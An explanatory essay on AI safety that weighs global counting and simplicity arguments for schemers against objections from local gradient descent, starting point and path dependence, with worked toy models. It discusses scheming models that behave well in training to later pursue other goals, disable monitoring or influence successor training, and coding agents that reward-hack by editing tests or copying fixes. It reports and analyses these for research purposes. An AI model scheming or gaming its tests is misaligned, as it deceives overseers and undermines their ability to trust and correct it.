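# Local gradient descent from a pretrained model versus global selection arguments

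## What selection arguments assume about training

A selection argument observes that policies of a certain kind earn high reward and infers that training will probably produce a policy of that kind. Writers on AI safety have argued in this way that powerful systems may come to pursue reward for its own sake, or may become schemers, which behave well in training as a means to goals they expect to pursue later. Critics answer that gradient descent, the method used in nearly all modern training, changes one existing model in small steps rather than choosing from all possible policies. A language model has usually learned from an enormous amount of text before reward-based training begins. If the critics are right, predicting which high-reward policy will emerge requires knowing where training began, and perhaps what happened along the way.

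### The stages of training

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. *Reward* is a number that scores the result. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat. The policy determines whether the heater switches on at a given temperature, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the model's reply.

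A neural network's *weights* are the adjustable numbers that determine its policy. *Gradient descent* measures the network's error on some examples (the *loss*), works out which small change in the weights would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. This is *local search*, because each step depends on the slope of the loss at the current weights and the procedure doesn't compare them with distant alternatives.

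Language models go through several rounds of training. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues that kind of training on a much smaller set of example answers, so that the model replies to questions instead of just continuing them. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the scorer is an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

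In classical RL, as Lambert points out, the policy starts out random. The thermostat in his example begins by switching the heater on and off regardless of the temperature, so it has no learned behavior worth preserving. RL on a language model starts from a pretrained model that already has many abilities, which developers often want to protect. They usually do this by penalizing *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution over outputs differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outputs x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two are identical and grows as P puts more weight on outputs that are rare under Q. Developers subtract β times the divergence from the reward, with P as the model being trained and Q as the starting model, so a large β keeps the trained model close to the starting one.

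### A coding agent with two ways to win

Suppose a developer uses RLVR to train an agent that repairs faulty programs, and the reward is 1 if the repaired program passes its tests. The agent can earn the reward by finding and fixing the fault. It can also edit the tests, store the expected outputs in a lookup table, or copy the official fix from the project's history. These last three are cases of *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) observes that tests cannot verify that legitimate engineering produced a passing patch. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by adding a second, hidden set of tests and calculating the drop from the visible score to the hidden one. For a database program, the visible tests cover three query commands one at a time, and the hidden tests can combine them. If training rewards only the visible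 score, the size of the drop does not affect the reward.

Suppose two developers use this same reward to train different models. One model tends to work patiently through bugs, while the other was pretrained on a lot of text about fooling test software. Can we tell from the reward alone which strategy each will learn?

*Global selection reasoning* predicts that training will produce whichever kind of high-reward policy is simplest, most dependable or (in a *counting argument*) most numerous, with little or no regard for what the model was like at the start. One objection is that RL can only strengthen behaviour the model tries. If a model never edits a test, it is never rewarded for editing tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which is broadly sympathetic to selection reasoning, accepts this objection. It suggests that many current models probably finish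 RL without learning some hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never explored them, and so their behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model.

The same essay makes selection reasoning more careful by splitting the prediction into two parts: how strongly training reinforces the behaviour that a given motivation produces, and an "implicit prior", which covers everything else that makes one motivation more likely than another. In its simple model of a coding agent, several motivations do equally well on the first part. These include a *reward-seeker*, which chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward, a competent schemer, and a patchwork of narrow motives that together cover every training situation. Since they tie on reward, their relative likelihood depends entirely on the prior.

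*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the coding case. Four base models were given documents about the test environment and then the same flawed coding reward. All four learned to exploit the tests, but the dominant exploit differed by base model. Reward could therefore determine whether a model hacks without determining which hack it learns.

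The problem is worse for motives, because there may be no difference in behaviour to measure. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* stresses that a schemer and a model that sincerely wants what its developers want can act identically throughout training. Which one emerges then depends on *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes training prefer one solution over another that fits the training signal equally well. Inductive bias includes more than the starting point. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) treats the design of the network and its initial weights as separate sources of it. In an example from the talk, a network is trained to sort blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and then the colours are swapped. Colour and form worked equally well as rules in training, yet according to the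 talk the network consistently goes by colour, so something other than the accidents of a particular start determines which rule it learns. The starting point therefore does not necessarily decide whatever the reward leaves undecided.

### Start, order and seed

People who say "the path matters" may mean any of three things. They may mean that the result depends on the *starting point*, which is the model's weights and behaviour when a training stage begins. They may mean *path dependence* in the strict sense, where changing the order of events changes the final model even if the starting point and total data stay the same. Or they may mean *seed dependence*, where results differ between runs that differ only in random choices, such as how the data is shuffled.

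The literature often uses "path dependence" as an umbrella term for several properties of training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines it as sensitivity to the details of training and divides it into properties including variance across seeds, sensitivity to early interventions, and how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one. The paper suggests that these properties tend to occur together but states that this is unproven. It leaves open whether runs that are consistent over time tend to be inconsistent with one another.

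Training outcomes can depend on the starting model without depending on the random seed. Suppose ten runs from one pretrained model all end in honest coding, and ten runs from another all end in test-editing. Anyone who saw only the first ten might wrongly conclude that the reward had determined the outcome. If runs from a single model instead split evenly between the two outcomes, that would count against the counting argument, but equally against a critic who had predicted the outcome from the model's character. Lambert advises developers to run several seeds on their best settings because the seed can have meaningful effects on the final model. He is discussing performance, and whether motives vary as much is a separate question.

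### A model with two weights

A model small enough to work by hand illustrates all of this. It has two weights, and its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2. The only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 2, so every point on the line w1 + w2 = 2 fits it perfectly.

Take as loss ½(w1 + w2 − 2)². Its slope is the same for both weights, namely w1 + w2 − 2, so each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount. With a step size of 0.25:

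- From (0, 0) the weights go to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.75), and settle at (1, 1).
- From (3, 0) they go to (2.75, −0.25), then (2.625, −0.375), and settle at (2.5, −0.5).

The difference w1 − w2 stays at its starting value, 0 or 3, throughout training because the data fix the sum but not the difference. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives the general rule for linear models, which is that initialisation sets the part of the weights that the data do not constrain, and gradient descent does not change it. Equivalently, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) explain in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* that gradient descent on a linear model ends at the perfect solution nearest its start. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) states explicitly that gradient descent can reach any perfect solution from a suitable start.

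The two solutions perform equally well in training but behave quite differently on other inputs. For example, on the new input (1, −1), one outputs 0 and the other outputs 3.

*Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) shows that gradient descent on one random example at a time also reaches the solution nearest its starting point, provided the steps are small enough and the model can fit all the data. So from a given starting point, a linear model trained until it fits all the data reaches the same solution whatever the data order or random seed.

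The order of training matters when training runs in separate stages, as it does for language models. If we add a second example that requires w1 = 3 and start at (0, 0), training on the original example and then only on the new one moves the weights to (1, 1) and then to (3, 1). Reversing the stages moves them to (3, 0) and then to (2.5, −0.5), so the same start and the same data produce different models. The starting point (3, 0) used earlier is the end of the first stage here, just as RL on a pretrained language model starts where pretraining ended. If training instead alternates between the two examples until both fit, the weights reach (3, −1) from any start, because no other point satisfies both, and the outcome can be predicted from the training signal alone.

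Local search can also take the weights far from their starting point. From (1000, 0) they move to (501, −499), a distance of more than 700, yet the difference between them is still 1000. Adding a small penalty on the size of the weights to the loss makes that difference gradually shrink to zero, so training ends close to (1, 1) wherever it began. The distance a model moves therefore doesn't determine how much of its starting point survives. Real networks are not linear, and the rule that training ends at the nearest solution applies to them only under certain conditions, roughly when the model stays close enough to its start for a linear approximation to describe it (the *lazy regime*).

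Suppose we ignore the starting point and ask whether w1 is larger than w2 in most solutions on the line. If w1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, it is larger in 90 per cent of them. If w1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, it is larger in 45 per cent. The line is infinitely long, so probability cannot be spread evenly over all of it, and "a random solution" has no meaning until someone chooses a distribution. Every selection argument therefore needs a *reference distribution*, stated or unstated, that gives weights to policies before reward is considered.

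This is less damaging to selection arguments than it may sound, because the starting point can go into the reference distribution. For RL with a KL penalty there is even an exact formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under the penalised objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where π₀(x) is the probability of output x under the starting model, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The starting model is the prior and reward is the evidence.

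The coding agent illustrates this with β = 0.1. Suppose the patient model initially produces an honest fix 30 per cent of the time, an exploit 1 per cent of the time and a failure otherwise. Fixes and exploits earn a reward of 1, and failures earn 0. At the optimum, the agent almost never fails, fixing the program 97 per cent of the time and exploiting the tests 3 per cent of the time. A model that starts with 1 per cent fixes and 3 per cent exploits ends with about 25 per cent fixes and 75 per cent exploits. In both cases, training nearly eliminates failure but leaves the ratio of fixes to exploits unchanged. If honest fixes pass only some of the tests and earn 0.6 on average, however, the patient model also ends up exploiting the tests about 65 per cent of the time. A reward advantage of about 0.34 is enough to cancel its initial 30-to-1 odds in favour of honest fixes.

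The formula describes the optimum, and a real run may stop well short of it, particularly if the model never samples the rare exploit. The formula also assigns probabilities to outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two motives that produce the same outputs. Without the penalty, maximising reward requires only that all the probability go to top-scoring outputs. How the probability is divided among them is left open, much like the position on the line.

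### What each kind of evidence can test

For models simple enough to analyse, researchers can prove exactly when the result of training depends on where it starts, but no proof settles whether a large language model meets the assumptions. Researchers can test a particular reference distribution by drawing network weights at random, keeping the networks that fit the data, and checking whether gradient descent finds the same kinds of solution with similar frequency. A close match would support global reasoning about networks trained from random weights, whereas further training of a pretrained model starts from weights it has already learned.

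Measurements of fine-tuned models can show how far weights and outputs moved, but distance alone is a poor guide to whether the starting point still matters, as the path from (1000, 0) illustrates. Only controlled experiments can separate the effects of starting point, order and seed, because they can change one while holding the others fixed, but cost mostly limits them to smaller models and shorter runs. Large training runs involve the systems people most want to predict, but developers seldom repeat such a run and usually change many things between one model and the next. It is therefore much easier to tell from these runs that a behaviour appeared or persisted than to tell why.

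## The case for reasoning over all high-reward policies

Before a training run starts, its developers know what they will reward but little about the intermediate models the run will pass through. If training ends in much the same place whatever those models look like, developers can still predict the outcome by comparing finished policies, as global selection reasoning does.

In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls this condition *low path dependence*. Similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution regardless of what happens early on, and the random seed should make little difference. Hubinger argues that a large network has so many weights that gradient descent can reach practically any policy with minimal loss, so inductive bias determines which one it reaches. Low path dependence also matters for safety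 work because later training would undo most early interventions. Under high path dependence, according to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, such interventions can have large effects on the finished model.

Part of Hubinger's evidence is *grokking*, in which a network trained on an arithmetic task seems to learn nothing useful for a very long time and then converges on exactly the right algorithm. What happened in the early period apparently made no difference. He also cites experiments that compare gradient descent with drawing networks at random. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence, though he argued separately for expecting schemers under high path dependence.

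*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether training will produce schemers, argues that grokking is weaker evidence than it looks. Every run might reach the same algorithm because gradient descent has to build a model's abilities in a certain order, and a process that could jump straight to the end might settle on a different one. Similarly, evolution may never have produced wheels because it has to work through intermediate forms, although wheels may also just be a handicap in most places. So if ten runs agree, that is a good reason to expect an eleventh to agree, but a much weaker reason to think we could have predicted the result by surveying all the high-reward policies. Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes does matter, but he also assesses the arguments that ignore it.

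### Counting the goals that earn full reward

Beyond assuming that the training path can be ignored, Hubinger assumes that training is thorough. If the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand edge, an agent may learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin, but developers can fix this by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines that they keep finding and correcting such cases until any model that still earns full reward must understand exactly what they want. The remaining models then differ only in why they do what the developers want.

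He compares them to people who follow the Bible perfectly, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to obey it, and Blaise Pascal because he fears hell. There is only one way to be Christ in this sense, and there are a few ways to be Luther, since one can identify the text and its authority in slightly different ways. But Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about it in the long term and expects punishment for disobedience. If most people who follow the Bible perfectly are Pascals, then perhaps most models that earn full reward are schemers.

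Carlsmith sets out the same counting argument in steps, using a model that earns reward by collecting gold coins during an *episode*, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well:

1. A model that earns full reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It has to want gold coins in this episode, or something that almost always goes along with them, or the reward itself.
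2. A schemer can have nearly any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.
3. So there are more scheming goals than non-scheming goals that lead to full reward.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 holds only if scheming is a good strategy. For example, if training would keep changing the model's goal no matter how well the model behaved, good behaviour would do less to serve that goal, and many of the goals on the list would no longer motivate scheming.

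A familiar objection to arguments like this is that factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Carlsmith's version largely avoids this objection because it counts only goals that earn full reward. The problem is the move from step 3 to step 4, which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject outright. Carlsmith calls the version that makes this move directly the *strict* counting argument, and he isn't sure how to make sense of it. On the most natural reading, training is equally likely to produce each goal on the list. That assumption needs justification, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could affect training.

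He compares this to Bob choosing a restaurant. Even if the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may go to a Mexican one because he likes Mexican food. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might reasonably spread their guesses evenly over the types of food rather than over the restaurants.

### How much the count depends on the weights

The chance of getting a schemer depends heavily on how the goals are weighted. Suppose that exactly 1,000 goals earn full reward in the coin game, and 999 of them are scheming goals. If each goal is equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 999/1,000, or 99.9 per cent. If the one non-scheming goal has 10,000 times the weight of each scheming goal, perhaps because the model was already close to having it, the chance falls to 999/(999 + 10,000), or about 9 per cent. If the two classes have equal total weight, as in the restaurant example,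 the chance is 50 per cent.

The list of goals is the same in all three cases. We can also change the list without changing training. If we count steel paperclips and plastic paperclips as separate goals, and split every other scheming goal in two, equal weighting gives scheming a probability of 99.95 per cent instead of 99.9. We therefore can't get a probability from the count without a reference distribution, and Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that his "count" is a loose stand-in for one.

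He also gives an example of how quickly a large ratio can disappear. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and one step of gradient descent can halve the space of remaining goals. Then a hundred steps of selection would cancel the ratio, and he understands that a very large run may have more than a million steps. This is encouraging only if something in training distinguishes schemers from non-schemers, such as the extra reasoning that scheming requires. If training affects both in the same way, the ratio will not change, however many steps there are.

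Hubinger describes this kind of gap in bits, where each bit is a factor of two, and says that developers are some number of bits "underwater". A ratio of 999 to 1 is about 10 bits, so a weight of 10,000, which is worth about 13 bits, more than makes up the difference. He thinks developers could probably cope with a gap of 10 bits, maybe just by combining several models, but a gap of 10,000 bits might require them to redesign training from scratch. He doesn't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

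Carlsmith puts more trust in what he calls the *hazy* counting argument, although he admits that it is informal and unprincipled. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training won't produce one. The argument depends partly on how many goals could lead a model to scheme. A model could also play along with training because it wants the lab's staff to get pay rises, but that is one very specific goal, and we can set it aside without a special reason.

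The example with 1,000 goals doesn't refute the hazy version of the counting argument, because that version makes no claim about ratios. For the same reason, a developer can't use it to work out whether the chance of a schemer is 9 per cent or 90. Carlsmith estimates the chance at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation, and has gone through ordinary pretraining and RL on varied real-world tasks. That figure also reflects his views on whether scheming would help the model achieve its goals and what disadvantages it would have.

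### Simplicity and speed

The weight given to each high-reward policy could come from the starting model, as it does in the formula for RL with a KL penalty. Hubinger's low-path-dependence case bases it on simplicity instead. He divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for finding ways to achieve goals, and a goal. Every model that earns full reward on hard tasks needs roughly the same picture of the world and the same procedure, so any difference in complexity has to come from the goal.

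A model that shares the developers' values must contain a full description of them, which gets longer as the values get more complicated. A Luther needs only a reliable way to identify what the developers want, but Hubinger thinks the description of this gets longer too. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the developers want, so schemers should have the advantage once the developers' aims are complicated enough. The argument is much weaker when the aim is simple. This is Hubinger's main reason for guessing that pretraining alone won't produce schemers, since it only trains a model to predict text.

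Carlsmith complains that people who make simplicity arguments are often vague about what they mean by simplicity. They might mean the length of the program needed to write the model's algorithm in an ordinary programming language, or the number of parameters the network uses to carry out the algorithm. Some writers seem to mean only that a result was more probable to begin with, in which case "schemers are simpler" just restates the counting argument.

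He then tries to estimate how many parameters this could save. A language model with a trillion parameters knows a great many concepts. If it devotes at most 1 per cent of its parameters to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes up at most a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. The actual saving is smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it, so it saves only the parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, which might take 50 parameters.

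However, a schemer has to do extra thinking. It has to work out that good behaviour in training serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to stop behaving well. Carlsmith supposes that a model performs up to 10,000 computational steps in sequence for each input and that the decision to play along takes at least 10 of them. On these numbers, scheming uses 0.1 per cent of the computation, a larger share than the 0.0001 per cent of the parameters it saves on the more generous estimate. He calls the calculation hazy and invites people who know more about network design to improve on it.

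But these numbers matter only if simplicity is important because it frees parameters that a model can use to earn more reward. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the idea that training favours simpler models even when reward is equal. In many formal treatments of simplicity, each additional bit of description halves the weight of a hypothesis. If gradient descent worked like that, a difference of 50 bits would multiply the odds in favour of the simpler model by about 10^15, even though 50 parameters are a negligible part of the network. The conclusion therefore depends largely on how strongly inductive bias favours simplicity, and Carlsmith sees no particular reason to think the bias is strong enough to outweigh the disadvantage of extra computation.

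Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doesn't expect this to help much. He points to language models of various sizes trained to translate. The smallest ones that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new text. He concludes that developers who want good performance will keep moving from methods that favour quick computation to methods that favour simplicity. Carlsmith answers that if schemers really lose much more in speed than they gain in simplicity, speed needs to matter only a little to outweigh that gain.

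Combining a strong preference for simplicity with low path dependence raises two further difficulties. If training always ends at the simplest long-term goal, then a model that collected gold coins throughout training might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest one. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and people who worry about schemers usually imagine goals with some connection to the training, such as acquiring gold forever.

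The other difficulty is that a schemer may lose its motive for scheming. A schemer is usually supposed to behave well so that training will leave its goal alone, but good behaviour won't protect the goal if training keeps simplifying it regardless. Hubinger has replied that a model might behave well on the chance that its goal is already the one training favours. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would reason like this if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest.

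### The behavioral selection model

In their behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start by asking which motives would lead an AI model to act in ways that cause training to preserve those motives.

Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, any computation inside the model that influences what the model does. Examples could include a habit of reading the tests before the program, or a general desire for reward. A single model can contain many cognitive patterns, which may compete for control of its actions.

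The next step is to draw a causal graph of the effects of those actions. For the coding agent from earlier, a pattern leads the agent to submit a certain patch, the patch passes the tests, and passing produces a reward. The reward causes training to strengthen the pattern, so the pattern still has influence when the model is deployed. That influence might give the model power over long-term outcomes. A pattern's *fitness* is how much its actions in training lead to its having influence in deployment.

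This explains the tie between reward-seekers, schemers and patchworks of narrow motives. A reward-seeker aims at a point on the graph that leads directly to influence, so whatever helps it reach that point also strengthens the pattern. The same is true of close relatives, such as a model that aims for a high score on each individual action, or one that aims to be deployed whether or not it earns reward. A schemer aims at a later point and needs influence in deployment to reach it. A patchwork aims at earlier points, such as making the visible tests pass or telling users what they like to hear.

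Fitness depends only on actions, and a reward-seeker, a schemer and a patchwork of motives all take the same actions in training, at least where a single course of action earns the most reward. All three will cheat on a test if cheating earns more reward. Their behavior differs later. A capable reward-seeker may find ways of getting a high score that never came up in training. A schemer may disable monitoring or influence the training of the next model. A patchwork is less dangerous in this respect, because motives that fit the training environments so closely are unlikely to produce a competent plan in a very different situation.

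If the scoring were perfect, the motives that the developers intended would also be maximally fit. But suppose that a coding agent sincerely wants to repair programs and that its tests are easy to edit. When a bug is too hard for it, this agent gets no reward, whereas an agent willing to edit the tests gets full reward. Each such reward strengthens whichever pattern led to the cheating.

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) works through similar conflicts for Agent-3, an imaginary future system whose developers give it a written specification of how to behave. The specification might tell it to be honest, but the people and AI systems that score its answers can only reward it for seeming honest. Training would preserve some parts of the specification better than others. Never threatening users doesn't lower a model's score, but refusing to take part in unethical projects lowers its marks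 for helpfulness. The specification might also require Agent-3 to act in the interests of humanity, but considering whether its company's work does so leaves less time for the work, so training would tend to favour whatever conclusion is convenient for the company.

Kokotajlo also gives a reason to doubt that these conflicts will be decisive. Scoring may become accurate enough that the behavior that follows the specification is almost always the behavior that gets rewarded in training. Training would then put little pressure against the intended motives, and they would be among the candidate motives that tie on reward.

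Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim that training will find a maximally fit motive, and their implicit prior leaves room for the starting point. But most of the difficulty in predicting the outcome then lies in the prior, and they mention path-dependent arguments only in passing. Their model also leaves out motives an AI system might develop by reflecting on its existing ones, or by picking up ideas from other AI systems after deployment. These could matter more than anything that happened in training.

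### Why leave out the path?

One practical reason to consider all high-reward policies is that nobody can yet predict which abilities and motives a large model will acquire, or in what order. Hubinger says that researchers understand even the inductive biases of training poorly. An argument from reward can at least start from what we know. Knowing little about the path training takes doesn't make it irrelevant, so anyone who leaves it out for this reason should be correspondingly less confident in the prediction.

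A stronger argument is that, with enough training, where a model ends up doesn't depend on the path it took. Carlsmith describes a model that could first develop long-term goals and try scheming, then gradually lose those goals because a reward-seeker doesn't need the extra reasoning. Or it could begin as a reward-seeker and drift into scheming because schemers can have simpler goals. Either way, it ends up wherever training favours overall. Kokotajlo gives a version of this argument for reward-seeking in particular. If a model has any goal other than reward, it will probably score less than it could have in some training situation, and training will change it until this stops happening.

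The argument works best when the policies differ in a way that training can act on. In the two-weight model, the effect of the starting point faded only with a penalty on large weights. Similarly, a long training run should remove a motive that regularly lowers reward, provided the model sometimes tries an alternative that earns more. If two motives earn exactly the same reward, training for longer makes no difference unless simplicity, speed or something else favours one of them.

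The last argument is that general motives do well in every new environment. Suppose developers notice their coding agent editing the tests and add tasks where the test files are locked. A habit of editing tests is useless there, so gradient descent has to add another habit to the patchwork, while a reward-seeker looks for another way to raise its score. Kokotajlo expects developers to keep adding environments, so a patchwork of habits would keep needing new ones that a more general motive wouldn't need.

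This is a good reason to expect broader motives as training becomes more varied, if the model is capable enough to work out the right action from a broad motive. It doesn't favor any particular broad motive, because schemers have the same advantage as reward-seekers, and so does a model that sincerely wants to do what its developers ask, as long as the scoring is accurate. In one of the possible outcomes Kokotajlo lists, the motive the model ends up with depends on which goals pretraining had already made more likely.

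## Objections from local search and starting point, and the replies

A network *overfits* when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern, so Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the reasoning behind counting arguments for scheming would also predict that networks nearly always overfit, but they don't.

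### Would counting predict overfitting?

Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers, from Caballero and colleagues (2022). Each number can have 10,000 values, so there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. There are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, functions that assign one of these sums to each problem. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of the functions answer all 992 correctly.

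Almost all of these functions are useless for addition. One drawn at random would get an unseen problem right about once in 20,000 tries. By a rough bound, fewer than one in 10^184,000,000 would get even half of the unseen problems right. Yet trained networks do generalise to problems they haven't seen. Wider networks also usually generalise better, although counting suggests that bigger networks should do worse because they can represent more of the bad functions.

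One objection is that real networks can't represent the bad functions, so those functions shouldn't be counted. Belrose and Pope rule this out with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a further test set. In one case, ordinary gradient descent reached 98.5 per cent on the test, while the poisoned solutions close to its path all scored below 53 per cent, where guessing would score 50. So the bad solutions exist, and ordinary training passes near them but still finds one that generalizes well.

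This result is strong evidence that gradient descent doesn't sample evenly from all the functions that fit the data. It isn't yet evidence about starting from a pretrained model, since a different inductive bias could explain it equally well. Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Hubinger, commenting under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, agrees that some people make the crude argument criticized there but says he does not. He wants to count the programs, or the network weight settings, that produce each function. This changes the answer because a huge number of programs can produce the same simple function.

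Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits, and the data points lie on a straight line. If drawing the line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 strings draw it. If memorising the points and then doing something arbitrary takes 60 bits, each function of that kind has only 2^40 strings. A billion such functions (about 2^30) would together have 2^70 strings, roughly a thousandth as many as the line. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalise, so the overfitting example no longer refutes the counting argument.

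The reply defends counting as a method but gives up the original count. Listing goals such as paperclips and staples doesn't tell us how many weight settings produce schemers, and nobody has worked out that number in any other way. The researcher Alex Turner complained that Hubinger's "only one" Christ makes no sense as a count of weight settings, because many settings produce identical behaviour. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the idea at a high level in a talk. He also concedes that it is hard to conclude anything about deception from the properties of randomly drawn weights. The claim that schemers take up more of the weight space may therefore be true, but it is an empirical claim that nobody has measured.

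Steven Byrnes also replies, in the comments on the essay, that Belrose and Pope count over the wrong set of models. He agrees that counting is evidence against a network being able to plan far ahead and deceive people, and a network with random weights certainly can't. But the worry is about powerful systems that already have those abilities. If a model has them, nearly any long-term goal will lead it to give the right answers in training, because it can work out that right answers serve its goal. A network that overfits has nothing similar to connect what it does in training with what it does elsewhere.

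A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the coin-collecting agents seem to contradict this. Developers fixed the agent that ran to the right by moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of its training levels, even though a vast number of strange policies would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes replies that these agents were nowhere near capable of scheming. He agrees that counting gives negligible evidence for disaster if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. He is also unsure whether scheming is a good way to think about the language models of the time.

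I think Byrnes is right that the addition example can't settle the matter.

Testing a network on new examples reveals overfitting, but a schemer would keep passing such tests. However, a model that can plan has already had a good deal of training, which may have given it motives as well as abilities. Counting the goals compatible with planning doesn't account for those motives.

Carlsmith replies by returning to the example of Bob and the restaurants. Suppose Bob played golf last week, although his city has far more cinemas than golf courses. We can infer little from this about where he eats, unless the same taste explains both choices. Similarly, the fact that networks generalise is evidence against schemers only if schemers lack whatever property makes networks generalise.

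Belrose and Pope suggest some properties of deep networks that might make training less likely to produce a schemer. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to build. They also favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Both properties are relevant, but neither is decisive. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can carry a long chain in the text, and every useful model already responds to small cues, such as the word "not" in an instruction.

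### What is a random goal?

The strict counting argument relies on the *principle of indifference*, which says to give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. Belrose and Pope think this principle is false. The faces of a die are equally likely because manufacturers design dice that way, and the principle fails even for dice if we count orientations in space, since dice almost never come to rest on a corner.

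*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to raise the problem we met with random points on the line w1 + w2 = 2. The paradox concerns a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on a circle, and a random chord, which is a line joining two points on the circle. The chord is longer than a side of the triangle with probability 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random goal" is ambiguous in the same way, because the phrase doesn't specify how the goal is chosen.

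A commenter objected that this hardly matters, because friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals we might choose. The post's author replied that this is just another counting argument, now over spaces of goals, and gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce blobs of brain and hardly any would produce legs. Yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AI systems that leave us alive.

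Unlike Belrose and Pope, this author gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train the systems. That seems about right. A large imbalance in the count is a reason to ask what in training would overcome it, but the comparison with legs shows that a selection process can overcome one completely.

Belrose and Pope also object that a model may not contain a goal in the sense that the count requires. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for several surgical plans, scores each for malpractice risk, and picks the one with the lowest risk. This system contains an explicit objective, but as it considers more plans, they expect it to find ones that exploit flaws in the scorer, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery,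 because nothing in the scorer's training would give such a plan an especially good score.

The example shows that an objective inside a system needn't describe what the system as a whole pursues. It is less persuasive for a model that can state an aim and reason about how to reach it. Carlsmith points out that people buy flights to New York because they want to go to New York, and that a capable model might be goal-directed in this ordinary way.

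Carlsmith also objects that refuting the counting argument leaves much of his case unanswered. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, he gives two arguments based on the course of training rather than a choice among finished models. (SGD is *stochastic gradient descent*, which estimates the slope from a few randomly chosen examples at a time.) In the first, a model develops a long-term goal by accident and later realises that behaving well in training would serve it. In the second, gradient descent creates the long-term goal because having it raises reward.

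### Reward as a multiplier

Turner's own objection concerns what reward does inside the training algorithm. In the simplest kind of RL on a language model, each answer changes the weights by

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(y|x)

where θ stands for the weights, α is the step size, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. A is the *advantage*, which here is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt.

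Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at a bug, and only one passes the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the successful attempt more likely and the failures less likely. Reward enters the calculation only as a number that scales the update, and the agent may never represent it.

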